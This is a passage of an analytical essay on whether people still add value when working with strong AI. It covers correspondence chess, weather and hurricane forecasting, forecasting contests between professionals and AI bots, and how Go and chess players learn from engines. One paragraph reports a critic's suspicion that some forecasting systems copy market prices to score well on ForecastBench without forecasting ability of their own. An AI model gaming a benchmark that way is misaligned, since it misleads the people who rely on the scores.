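In July of the same year, the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky tested whether a strong player could make up for a weaker engine. He played four games against Stockfish 5, rated 3,290, with help from the 2008 version of Rybka, rated about 3,050 (Naroditsky, 2014, *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*). A 240-point deficit predicts a score of 0.2 per game, so Rybka alone should have scored about 0.8 points in four games. Naroditsky and Rybka together scored half a point, from one draw.

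Four games prove little, but Naroditsky's comments show how the partnership went wrong. In the first game he "blindly followed" Rybka's top suggestion and made what he called the decisive mistake. In another, tired after a long defense, he quickly played a move that Rybka briefly ranked first, and ruined a position he could probably have held. In a third he rejected Rybka's recommendation, which was correct, and lost. He drew the remaining game by ignoring Rybka's scores and choosing an opening he knew well, which led to a completely blocked position. Stockfish rated its own position as clearly better but moved its pieces back and forth for fifty moves without making progress. Naroditsky understood blocked positions better than either engine, but in the other games he couldn't tell when to trust Rybka, much like the doctors in the diagnostic trials.

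### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and send it by post, email or a server. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, so its world championships have become contests between centaurs, or people working with engines. Finals often take two years or more. With that much time, anything a person can add to an engine is most likely to show up in these games.

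The clearest change over the years is the rise in draws. The table shows a selection of results collected by the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA).

| World championship final | Years | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 43 | 36% |
| 18th | 2003–2005 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
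| 22nd | 2007–2010 | 136 | 80 | 59% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 136 | 120 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 88% |

The winners needed fewer and fewer wins. In the 18th final, when good engines were already easy to get, Joop van Oosterom of the Netherlands won eight of his 14 games (ICCF, *World Championship 18 Final*). In the 29th, Aleksandr Dronov of Russia took the title with three wins and 13 draws (ICCF, *World Championship 29 Final*). Between those finals, the share of games with a winner fell from about a third to a tenth.

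The 32nd final, which the American Jon Edwards won, came even closer to being all draws than its percentage suggests. One competitor, Steffen Bock, lost 13 of his 16 games. He seems to have forfeited nearly all of them, since *Lengthy Correspondence* (The Spectator, 2022) noted that they stopped abruptly in satisfactory positions. The same article counted only one ordinary decisive result in the 120 games that didn't involve Bock. The full results table in Edwards (2023), *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, shows four wins in those games, as does a forum tally, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. One of the four came from a clerical error by Edwards's opponent, so at most three were ordinary wins. Edwards took the title on a tie-break with two wins, one from the clerical error and the other against Bock.

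Edwards's account of his own games is the best evidence of what a person could still add, and when. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he described two wins from before neural-network engines, which judge positions with a network trained on many examples instead of hand-written rules.

In one game, against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, a standard opening book recommended castling on move 21, and the engines of the time favored it because it kept an extra pawn. But castling led to an endgame that was a certain draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a different endgame, which he had worked out he could win. The engines could not confirm this because the win was too many moves ahead.

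The other win came in 2017 against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 Edwards made a bishop move that seemed to lose a knight, and engines still scored it as bad after days of analysis. But if Black took the knight, White could sacrifice a bishop next to Black's king and force a win. The engines confirmed this only after Edwards entered the sacrifice himself. He knew where to look because he had written a book about that type of sacrifice, so the human contribution here was chess skill he had built up without the engine. Lobanov saw the danger too late, and although he avoided the sacrifice, he still lost.

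Edwards tried something similar in the 32nd final, against Sergey Osipov of Russia. He planned to force one of Black's pawns forward, step by step, until he could break through on the other side of the board. He needed 37 moves to force the pawn to the square he wanted. The next step would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let Osipov claim a draw under the rules. Edwards tried another way, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

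Edwards had spent thousands of hours on the championship. In an interview about it, *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* (Carter, 2022), he mentioned that Osipov had made almost all of his moves within a day. With strong machines on both sides, spending far more human time seems to have added nothing to the score.

Later events look much the same. Ten players share the title from the 33rd final, which ran from 2022 to 2025. Uski (2023) reported in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* that the first 55 games to finish were all draws. Nine wins appeared in December 2023, after Dronov, one of the finalists, had died. ICCF's *World Championship 33 Final* page for one of Dronov's games records a win for Olaf Hesse, one of the ten champions. The most likely explanation for the tie is that each champion received a win over Dronov and drew every other game, which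 would mean that none of them won the title by outplaying an opponent.

### What the draws mean

All these draws could mean either that people no longer add anything to their engines or that play has become so nearly perfect that even a real advantage cannot change the result. Most experts believe chess is a draw with best play, and a small improvement won't turn a draw into a win unless the opponent makes a large enough mistake.

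Such results can be weak evidence of differences in playing strength. If one player won all three of the ordinary decisive games in a run of 120 and drew the other 117, the score would be 61.5 out of 120, or 51.25 percent. Under the Elo formula, that corresponds to a lead of only 9 rating points. A player could understand the game far better than the opposition and have almost no way to prove it. Organizers of engine tournaments deal with the same problem by starting games from unbalanced positions. Testing centaurs against engines in that way could provide much more information than another two-year final.

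More draws between experts with powerful computers fit both explanations, so the useful evidence comes from weaker players. If it takes a skilled person to reach nearly perfect play, a weak correspondence player should still lose to a strong one. If the engine gets there by itself, the two should draw. In a small championship qualifying group that finished by March 2025, according to ICCF, six players with ratings from 1,938 to 2,410 drew all 15 games among themselves. The formula predicts that the lowest-rated of the six should score only about 0.06 against the highest, yet they drew. (All six beat the seventh entrant, who had a rating of 1,525 and lost every game.)

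This was one small group, and ratings in correspondence chess may reflect a player's past equipment as much as skill. Still, the result suggests that play at this level is close to perfect and that achieving it no longer requires a skilled person. If so, both explanations are largely right.

Edwards disagreed in his magazine article. He called it a fantasy that anyone could draw with correspondence grandmasters by running Stockfish on a laptop, and challenged those who believed it to prove it. He thought engines still fell short at long-term planning in fixed structures, where the pawns block each other and the pieces have to maneuver behind them. But some of his own evidence suggests that even strong players' results depended heavily on their computers. He explained the poor result of Russian players in the Correspondence Chess Olympiad mainly by sanctions, which had cut them off from high-performance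 computers. Edwards himself had two servers that, with his software, could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from irreducible error assumes that trained people already perform close to the limit. Chess also has a limit, but engines reached it while unaided people remained hundreds of rating points below. A limit therefore protects the human role only if people can get close to it without the machine.

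### When it ended

Chess writers disagree widely about when the human contribution ended. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in 2018 that the centaur era in chess "lasted barely a decade", which would mean it ended in about 2008 if it began in León. He thought it lasted a year at most in Go. Top players might have helped the program AlphaGo in 2016, he wrote, when it lost one game to the Korean champion Lee Sedol, but they would only have been a burden to the stronger 2017 version. Marginal Revolution's 2024 post was vaguer, saying that engines had for years been too strong for the centaur strategy to make sense. In Carter's interview, Edwards said in late 2022 that computers were still "miserable planners". In his much gloomier 2023 article, he warns that other professions will soon face the same pressure.

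The disagreement comes partly from differences in time per move. In games of an hour or two, centaurs were at best slightly ahead by 2014, about 16 years after León. In 2017, with days to think, Edwards could still find a winning idea that engines had missed. More time lets a person direct the engine toward lines it would otherwise neglect, although it also lets the engine search deeper by itself. Nobody has shown a clear human contribution since strong neural-network engines became widely available around 2020, and one would be very hard to show when nearly all games are drawn. A fair estimate is therefore that the human contribution lasted 10 to 20 years from the first public partnership, with the longer figure applying only to slow play.

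Gwern also thought the partnership might have ended sooner. He pointed out that serious research on computer chess had largely stopped after Deep Blue and that the Freestyle tournaments had ended. The engines' development thus depended on people's effort as well as the game's difficulty. An industry that spends heavily on AI could close a similar gap faster.

The person's job of choosing between programs has since been automated too. Marginal Revolution quoted a *Wired* report on a system developed by Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It combined up to ten decision-making systems, each trained for a different strategy, and switched to another when one got stuck. It played better than DeepMind's AlphaZero alone. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point when they say that an AI can use tools too.

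avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, turned Gwern's remarks into a general rule. The post's title says that no useful combination of person and machine will last for more than ten years, because people will soon be "only a liability". Gwern's own quoted comment is less definite. It calls the chess and Go cases "not very comforting precedents" and says that the centaur idea was nice but does not work. As a rule for all tasks, the ten-year limit is weak: it rests on two board games, and slow chess may already be an exception.

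A commenter on the post, norswap, objected that games in which both players see everything and have a limited set of moves are a poor guide to other human work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalize from the same games when the lesson was encouraging. That is a fair criticism of them, but it doesn't answer norswap's objection to the rule. If chess is too narrow to generalize from, it can't show whether centaurs have a future in other work.

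Chess leaves out one of the main ways people improve on machines, which is by knowing a relevant fact the machine lacks, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. The engine already has every fact about the position, so a player can help only by reasoning about it better.

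## Forecasting weather and world events

In forecasting, unlike in chess, a person may know a relevant fact that the machine lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect irreducible error to keep AI from meaningfully outperforming trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Weather forecasters have worked with computer predictions for more than half a century, so their record shows how the human contribution changes as the machine improves. The record for world events is much shorter, but professional forecasters and AI systems have competed on the same questions since 2024.

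### The limit that chance sets

Forecasters of yes-or-no events often measure accuracy with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Suppose that p is the best probability anyone could give with the information available, and that a forecaster gives q instead. Her expected score is

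p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the irreducible error. The second is her own error, the only part a better forecaster could remove. If p is 0.7 and she gives 0.8, she can expect a score of 0.22, while a perfect forecaster would expect 0.21. That difference would be noticeable only over a great many questions. Someone who gave 0.3 would expect 0.37, so only forecasters who are already close to the limit are hard to distinguish from a perfect one.

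A limit on forecast accuracy also does more to keep human forecasters from being surpassed than to keep them useful. If a person and a machine both forecast as accurately as possible, the machine can't beat her, but she can't improve on its forecasts either. She could still judge whether a forecast was sensible, which an overseer needs to do.

Nobody can observe p, and it changes with the information available. Whether a storm will reach a town may be a toss-up to someone with a barometer and nearly certain to someone with satellite pictures. Weather seems to have a true limit, since small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until, after about two weeks, they overwhelm the forecast for any particular day. But at shorter range, error that looks irreducible may only reflect the limits of current methods.

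### What weather forecasters added

Most modern weather forecasts start with a computer simulation of the atmosphere. Another program then corrects the simulation's systematic errors, such as always predicting temperatures two degrees too high in a certain valley. Meteorologists call the results guidance. A forecaster compares the guidance from several simulations with recent observations, decides how much to trust each simulation, and changes whatever looks wrong.

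In a 2014 paper, *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues measured how much this work improved the forecasts at a US government center. For rain, the center's forecasters relied on observations for the first hours and almost entirely on blends of the models beyond 36 hours. They drew the rainfall contours by hand. For temperatures three to seven days ahead, they weighted each model and could then edit the result at 448 places.

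The rain forecasts have the longest record. Meteorologists grade them with a threat score, which is the area where heavy rain was both forecast and observed, divided by the area where it was forecast, observed or both. For two decades, forecasters scored 20 to 40 percent higher than the two main American models at predicting an inch or more of rain over the next day. They led the stronger European model, which they had used since the mid-2000s, by 5 to 15 percent.

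The models improved greatly during those years. One American model's threat score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. Novak and colleagues calculated that, at its long-term rate of improvement, the model would need about 13 years to reach the forecasters' current score. A similar calculation for 2001 had given 14 years, so the forecasters had kept nearly the same lead for a decade. They kept it because every improvement in the model also gave them a better starting point, which strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

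When predicting temperature, the forecasters beat the corrected guidance from an American model by 4 to 5 percent even when they issued their forecasts four hours before it came out. Their small changes to the guidance improved it by about 5 percent, and their rare changes of 8°F or more improved it by about 15 percent. These large changes resemble Meehl's broken legs, but unlike the clinicians who overruled formulas, the forecasters were usually right to make them. One likely reason is that weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right.

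But all of these comparisons were with a single model. The center also had an automatic rain forecast that averaged many models and corrected their biases, and it was ready about an hour before the forecasters' own. In 2012 the forecasters did no better than this automatic forecast, even for extreme rain. For temperatures five to seven days ahead, a corrected average of many runs of the European model was significantly better than the forecasters' predictions. Novak and colleagues wrote that their results raised the question of whether human superiority had ended, though they had only two years of data on this point and looked at only two kinds of forecast.

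The center's staff deserve some credit for the program's results, because they retuned it about every six weeks. They were applying some of their skill to the software instead of the daily forecast, the kind of shift to a wider task that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth (2015), in *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts*, found that local offices' official forecasts and guidance had both improved significantly since the late 1960s. In the last two years of their data, experimental guidance based on the European model gave more accurate probabilities of rain than the official forecasts. The forecasters did not yet have that guidance, so the result doesn't show whether they could have improved on it.

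### Hurricanes since 2025

The newest weather models learn patterns from past weather instead of simulating the physics. The US National Hurricane Center began using one of them, built by Google DeepMind, in its official forecasts in 2025 (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Since then, its forecasters have made the official forecast with access to the AI's answer as well as everything else they know. Subtracting the AI's accuracy from that of the official forecast gives a rough measure of the human contribution.

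For a storm's track, that contribution has been negative. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the DeepMind model had a lower overall track error in the 2025 Atlantic season than any other forecast compared, including the official one. Preliminary figures in WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) also put it ahead of the best programs for combining older models. It led again in 2026, outperforming the official track forecasts by as much as 30 percent at five days through the first week of September, according to Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). On intensity, the model and the official forecasts were about equally accurate, and a program that combines several models and corrects their biases did best.

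Meanwhile, the Hurricane Center's forecasts were improving. In 2025 its Atlantic track forecasts beat their 2020–2024 average at every lead time, according to CIRA's *New Publication*, a notice from a research institute at Colorado State University. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October, slides from NOAA, the Center's parent agency, show an average five-day error about half the recent norm. The official forecast beat nearly every model, but DeepMind's was level with it or slightly better. Someone who compared the Center only with its own past would have seen a success, as they would have in the invented profession, where team scores rose every year while the human contribution disappeared.

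One season is a small sample, and Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) note in the *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* that the Center issued fewer forecasts than average in 2025. That makes the second season important, although Lowry's figures for it stop in early September.

The forecasters also give up some accuracy on purpose. Lowry explains that a model's predicted track can swing every six or twelve hours, while the Center prefers gradual changes because officials have to decide on evacuations. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in 2026, the DeepMind model had much lower track errors than the official forecast, but its early predictions jumped around far more. Steadiness has value that track-error scores don't measure, but it is fairly easy to automate, so it may not keep people in the job for long.

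Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company's model can give an extra day of warning. If so, some of the error that earlier forecasters had to accept was reducible. Similarly, Novak and colleagues found that by about 2012, seven-day forecasts of maximum temperature were as accurate as three-day forecasts had been in the late 1980s, so a forecaster in 1988 who thought she was close to the limit of accuracy would have been badly wrong.

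### Professional forecasters against bots

Forecasters have no simulation of world politics to guide them on questions about elections or wars, so they combine news, statistics on how often similar things have happened, and judgment. Large language models can now do this too. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has tested programs built on these models ("bots") against its Pros, forecasters it selects for their strong records.

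Ben Wilson of Metaculus describes the method in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). In spring 2026, ten Pros and the bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it and see one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then combined each group's forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

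For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability the bot team gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the Pro team gave to it. If the bots gave 50 percent and the Pros 60, the score is −18. Zero is parity, and a positive average would mean that the bots did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
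| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer score comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The interval beside it is estimated from the reported p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 93 times in 100.

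Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction in April 2025, at the start of the bots' worst season. A score of −20 corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1 percent. Luck can't easily explain that improvement, because the two intervals are far apart. The further change between spring and summer could easily be luck.

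Neither 2026 result proves a tie. The summer interval is consistent with a true lead of about six points for either side, more than half the gap in the first season. The Pros also still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually, although they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. "The bots" refers only to the best of them, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08 in the summer.

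The prediction has held so far, since the bots have not outperformed a team of trained people. But it looked much safer when people had a clear lead, and that lead became too small to measure within about a year.

### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from data series such as stock prices, and half from "market" questions, which the Institute takes from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms.

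In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Seventeen systems ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions in a preliminary ranking. In April, superforecasters had still led the best AI on market questions by 0.039 to 0.059 in Brier scores, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

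Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticized the July announcement in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, although research shows that they do better in teams. AI systems now answer newer questions, so the Institute has to estimate how hard the two sets of questions were and adjust for the difference. The Institute concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

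Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices, which can produce good scores without any forecasting ability of their own. The Institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own output, had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

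Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the matter, but it is right that the baseline is old. This weakens the case for parity less than it might seem to, because the Metaculus contests don't have this problem. The Pros there answer the same questions as the bots, in the same season, and can discuss them. Good Judgment praised those contests for keeping the human benchmark current and noted that the Pros had led them all "by a large margin". Metaculus has since published the spring and summer results, in which the Pros no longer have a large lead.

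Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is harder to answer. Most questions in both tests resolve soon and have clear answers, while the company's clients tend to ask about unfamiliar situations with little data. There is no good public record of how AI does on those.

The Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment warns that a round designed like the last one would make the baseline recent again only for a while and would not address the company's other objections.

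### Do forecasters improve on the AI they use?

When people and AI forecast equally well, a forecaster using the AI may still beat the AI alone. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the Metaculus Pros do this too, they are already human-AI teams, and the gap between their scores and the bots' scores roughly measures what the people add. That contribution would have fallen from about 20 points to roughly zero. This measure is imprecise because the Pros may be using weaker AI than the bots they compete against.

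In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, the best-known experiment on AI assistance, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave some of their 991 participants an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, which made their forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate. This result shows the benefit of having the assistant, but it doesn't show whether people improved on the assistant's own forecasts.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test for world events, in which skilled forecasters revise a strong AI system's probabilities and both versions are scored on the same questions. Good Judgment keeps people involved in all its client work and says that language models have not equaled its superforecasters there, but it calls the sample small and gives no scores. The nearest thing to a direct test is the Hurricane Center's record, where forecasters who had the AI's track forecast made it less accurate.

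Combining human and AI forecasts may still help when the two are equally accurate. If two forecasters have the same Brier score, the simple average of their probabilities scores better than either, by a quarter of the average squared difference between those probabilities. Suppose a person and an AI are equally accurate but always differ by ten percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would improve the score by 0.0025, an eighth of the superforecasters' lead on market questions in April. This small gain is guaranteed only if the forecaster averages mechanically. A forecaster who adjusted the AI's answer by intuition could easily lose it, as the radiologists did with the chest X-rays.

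### A limit or a crossing point

People and machines would forecast about equally well if both had come close to the irreducible error. They would also do so for a short time if AI were overtaking people.

The spring results count somewhat against the first explanation. Two teams that both gave the best possible probability would agree, but the spring interval implies that the teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points on a question, as they would if one gave the outcome 50 percent and the other 60. At least one team must therefore have been some way from the best forecast. By itself, disagreement of that size implies only a little room for improvement, but the teams may also share errors that don't show up as disagreement.

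Human forecasters have also beaten market prices at least once. On 16 US Senate races in November 2026, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket 0.101, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Those figures assumed a result in Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters were ahead either way. Races in the same election tend to swing together, and the superforecasters' advantage came largely from being more confident in Democrats who won, so the result is closer to one good forecast than to sixteen independent ones.

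People in the field increasingly expect AI to overtake human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a few top superforecasters said they were no longer confident they could beat the bots. De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, now thinks judgment matters less than he had supposed. He thinks people often use judgment in place of analysis that would take them too long, and an AI can do that analysis. If he is right, forecasting is more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

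Future seasons could tell the two explanations apart. If people are near the limit, the bots' score should stay around zero however much the models improve, and averaging the two teams' forecasts should help less and less. If the bots are overtaking people, their score should become clearly positive against a fresh team of Pros. The contests are too small to show such a lead quickly. With as much variation between questions as in the spring, it would take about 320 questions to have even a 50 percent chance of a true two-point lead reaching statistical significance, and the Pros answered 99. Another season or two without a significant lead would be weak evidence for a limit.

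A quicker test might compare only bots. Metaculus could keep the bots that reached parity in 2026 running unchanged and enter newer ones beside them, with the same news and the same questions. If the 2026 forecasts were already about as accurate as possible, the newer bots would score barely better. If the newer bots kept winning by a wide margin, the error that people and AI shared in 2026 was reducible.

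## How much people learn from stronger machines

Even if forecasting bots overtake people and people add nothing to the bots' answers, people could still learn from the bots and become better at forecasting without them. Salomon and colleagues would call this an effect *of* the technology. The best evidence that it happens comes from board games, where professional players train with programs far stronger than they are and then have to compete without them.

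### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Other strong programs became freely available in 2017, and professionals soon began to train with them.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, the program KataGo chose its own move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. A move's quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's gives 52 percent, the player's move scores 97.

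By this measure, professional play hardly changed for 66 years and then improved sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also identified the move at which each game first departed from all earlier games. After AlphaGo, this move came sooner, which suggests that players had become more willing to abandon traditional openings.

Those first new moves improved by about 1.1 percentage points, and other moves by about 0.6. Before AlphaGo, the new moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves at the same stage of the game. Afterward they were only about 0.1 points worse, so trying something new put players at almost no disadvantage.

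*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examines the first 30 moves of almost 25,000 major Go games from 2015 to 2019. Before strong programs came out, the average professional move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterward, that loss shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30.5 percent. Players also chose the program's best move more often, and made about a third fewer errors that lowered their chance of winning by ten points or more. Tournaments ban the programs during play, so the players themselves had improved.

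Just seeing AlphaGo's games seems to have taught professional Go players very little. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) analyzed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. Play barely improved in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, but improved markedly after the open-source program Leela Zero came out in October 2017. Leela Zero showed its users several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the likely continuation. They conclude that people learn from a machine's reasoning and not from its moves alone. But players could also use Leela Zero to analyze any position as often as they liked, and that may have mattered just as much.

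They also looked at players whose compulsory military service in South Korea cut them off from the programs for 18 to 24 months. The conscripts showed no lasting improvement, while the other players did. The conscripts also played few tournament games, so lack of practice may have held them back. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that all professionals were improving for some unrelated reason.

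### Memory or judgment

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had raised their scores just by memorizing a program's openings. They removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the remaining moves had improved too. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet the quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose.

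These tests are good evidence that players weren't memorizing whole sequences, but Go players learn many openings one corner at a time, so a position can be new as a whole even if every corner is familiar. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counted the patterns that the first eight moves in a corner formed in professional games. The four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 percent of the total before strong programs came out, and as much as 37 percent afterward. The most popular pattern of the new era had almost never appeared before. Professionals were leaving the old openings earlier, as Shin and colleagues found, but many were switching to the same few replacements.

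Players also spent less time on these corner patterns and more on the later part of the game, as one would expect if they had prepared the patterns at home. The best players copied the most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of those used by the top tenth of players and 52.6 percent of those used by the bottom tenth.

The evidence that players' general judgment improved is much weaker. Better judgment should have improved their play throughout the game, but Shin, Kim and Kim found gains in each player's first 50 moves (roughly the first 100 moves of the game) and none from the 51st to the 140th. Players still had plenty to learn, since they were furthest behind the program between their 31st and 60th moves.

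Choi and colleagues found a similar decline by comparing professionals under 27 with older ones, on the assumption that younger players used the programs more. The younger players improved by 0.203 points per move more than the older players over the first 30 moves of the game, but by only 0.050 points per move more over the first 180. Multiplying each figure by the number of moves shows that about two thirds of the younger players' extra gain came in the first 30 moves. After that, their extra gain per move was about a tenth as large.

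Choi and colleagues think Go programs help players most in the opening because players face the most uncertainty there. A simpler explanation is that openings recur, so players can use the ones they study at home, while the middle of a game almost never repeats.

The middle of the game may also have become harder. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. This "tension" has risen in professional games, so a player who makes as many mistakes as before may have improved. But the rise began around 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo can't have caused the early part of the rise.

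Professionals still find the later stages of the game difficult. In games since 2016 that either side could still win, they made almost no serious errors in the first 40 moves. They made one on about 5 to 10 percent of moves between moves 80 and 150, and on nearly 15 percent by moves 170 to 190. A mixed group of tournament programs made serious errors less than half as often overall as professionals did. Professionals clearly learned a lot about openings and the play that follows directly from them, but it is uncertain how much their judgment improved beyond that.

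### Did chess players become more accurate?

Chess players have trained with computers for much longer, but their ratings are hard to compare across decades. An Elo rating depends only on results against other rated players, so if everyone improved equally, no rating would change. A rating can also rise without any improvement. Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, describes an American prisoner, Claude Bloodgood, who ranked second on the national list in 1997 with a rating of 2,789. He had organized many events among a small group of low-rated inmates and gained hundreds of points from them. A writer who examined his games estimated his real strength at 2,300 at most.

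The international list also has problems. It has grown from 555 players to about 560,000, and the international federation has changed the entry requirements several times and occasionally given players free points. Only two players had passed 2,700 in the early 1970s, but 35 were above that level in July 2026. The ratings alone can't show how much of this rise reflects better play.

Researchers therefore use engines to judge the moves themselves. A common measure is average centipawn loss, where a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. As Lichess' *Exact, Exacting* explains, a move that loses 100 centipawns is as damaging as giving up a pawn, though the player may end up with a worse position instead of losing a piece. A lower average means more accurate play.

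Studies of this kind suggest that players did improve. In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci (2024) analyzed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and found that they improved substantially in the late 1990s, with personal computers and the internet, and again in the late 2010s, with neural-network engines. Younger top players gained more from the first period and adults more from the second. A study of 24,000 games, reported in Nautilus, found that performance rose throughout the twentieth century, and faster in the 1990s. According to Howard, move-by-move research suggests that a player rated 2,700 today is about as strong as one rated 2,700 in 1971, so the higher ratings at the top mostly reflect stronger play.

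The share of the improvement that came from engines is harder to determine. The internet also gave players more opponents and easy access to old games, and many more people now compete. Accuracy scores can also overstate a player's skill, because they give full credit for opening moves copied from an engine at home. Among the best players, the gains look small. *The Best Chess Players Over Time*, a Chess.com analysis that converts accuracy into estimated ratings, ranks Magnus Carlsen's best year first, but three earlier champions come extremely close, including Kasparov, who retired in 2005.

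### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A player who trains with an engine usually has to work out why its moves are good. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it chose in a position with worse lines that it had searched and rejected. At each step of a line, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers. Write z⁺ for the activity at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ for the activity at the same step of a rejected one. The researchers looked for a third list, v, that satisfied

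v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step t

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Such a v represents something that is more present in the chosen line than in the rejected one, such as control of the center. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. They also preferred lists with few nonzero numbers, to keep each concept simple.

To avoid elementary ideas, the researchers used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. They then filtered the concepts in two ways.

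The researchers first filtered the concepts by whether another network could learn them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving it, trained that version on some of those positions, and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

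The second filter was novelty. The researchers collected 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and checked which set's patterns could better reconstruct each concept. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games consistently reconstructed it better, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Of every thousand original concepts, 17 or 18 would have survived both filters.

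Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and tried again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterward. In one example position, most players would capture a pawn on the side of the board where the fighting was. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood such plans and were not just guessing better.

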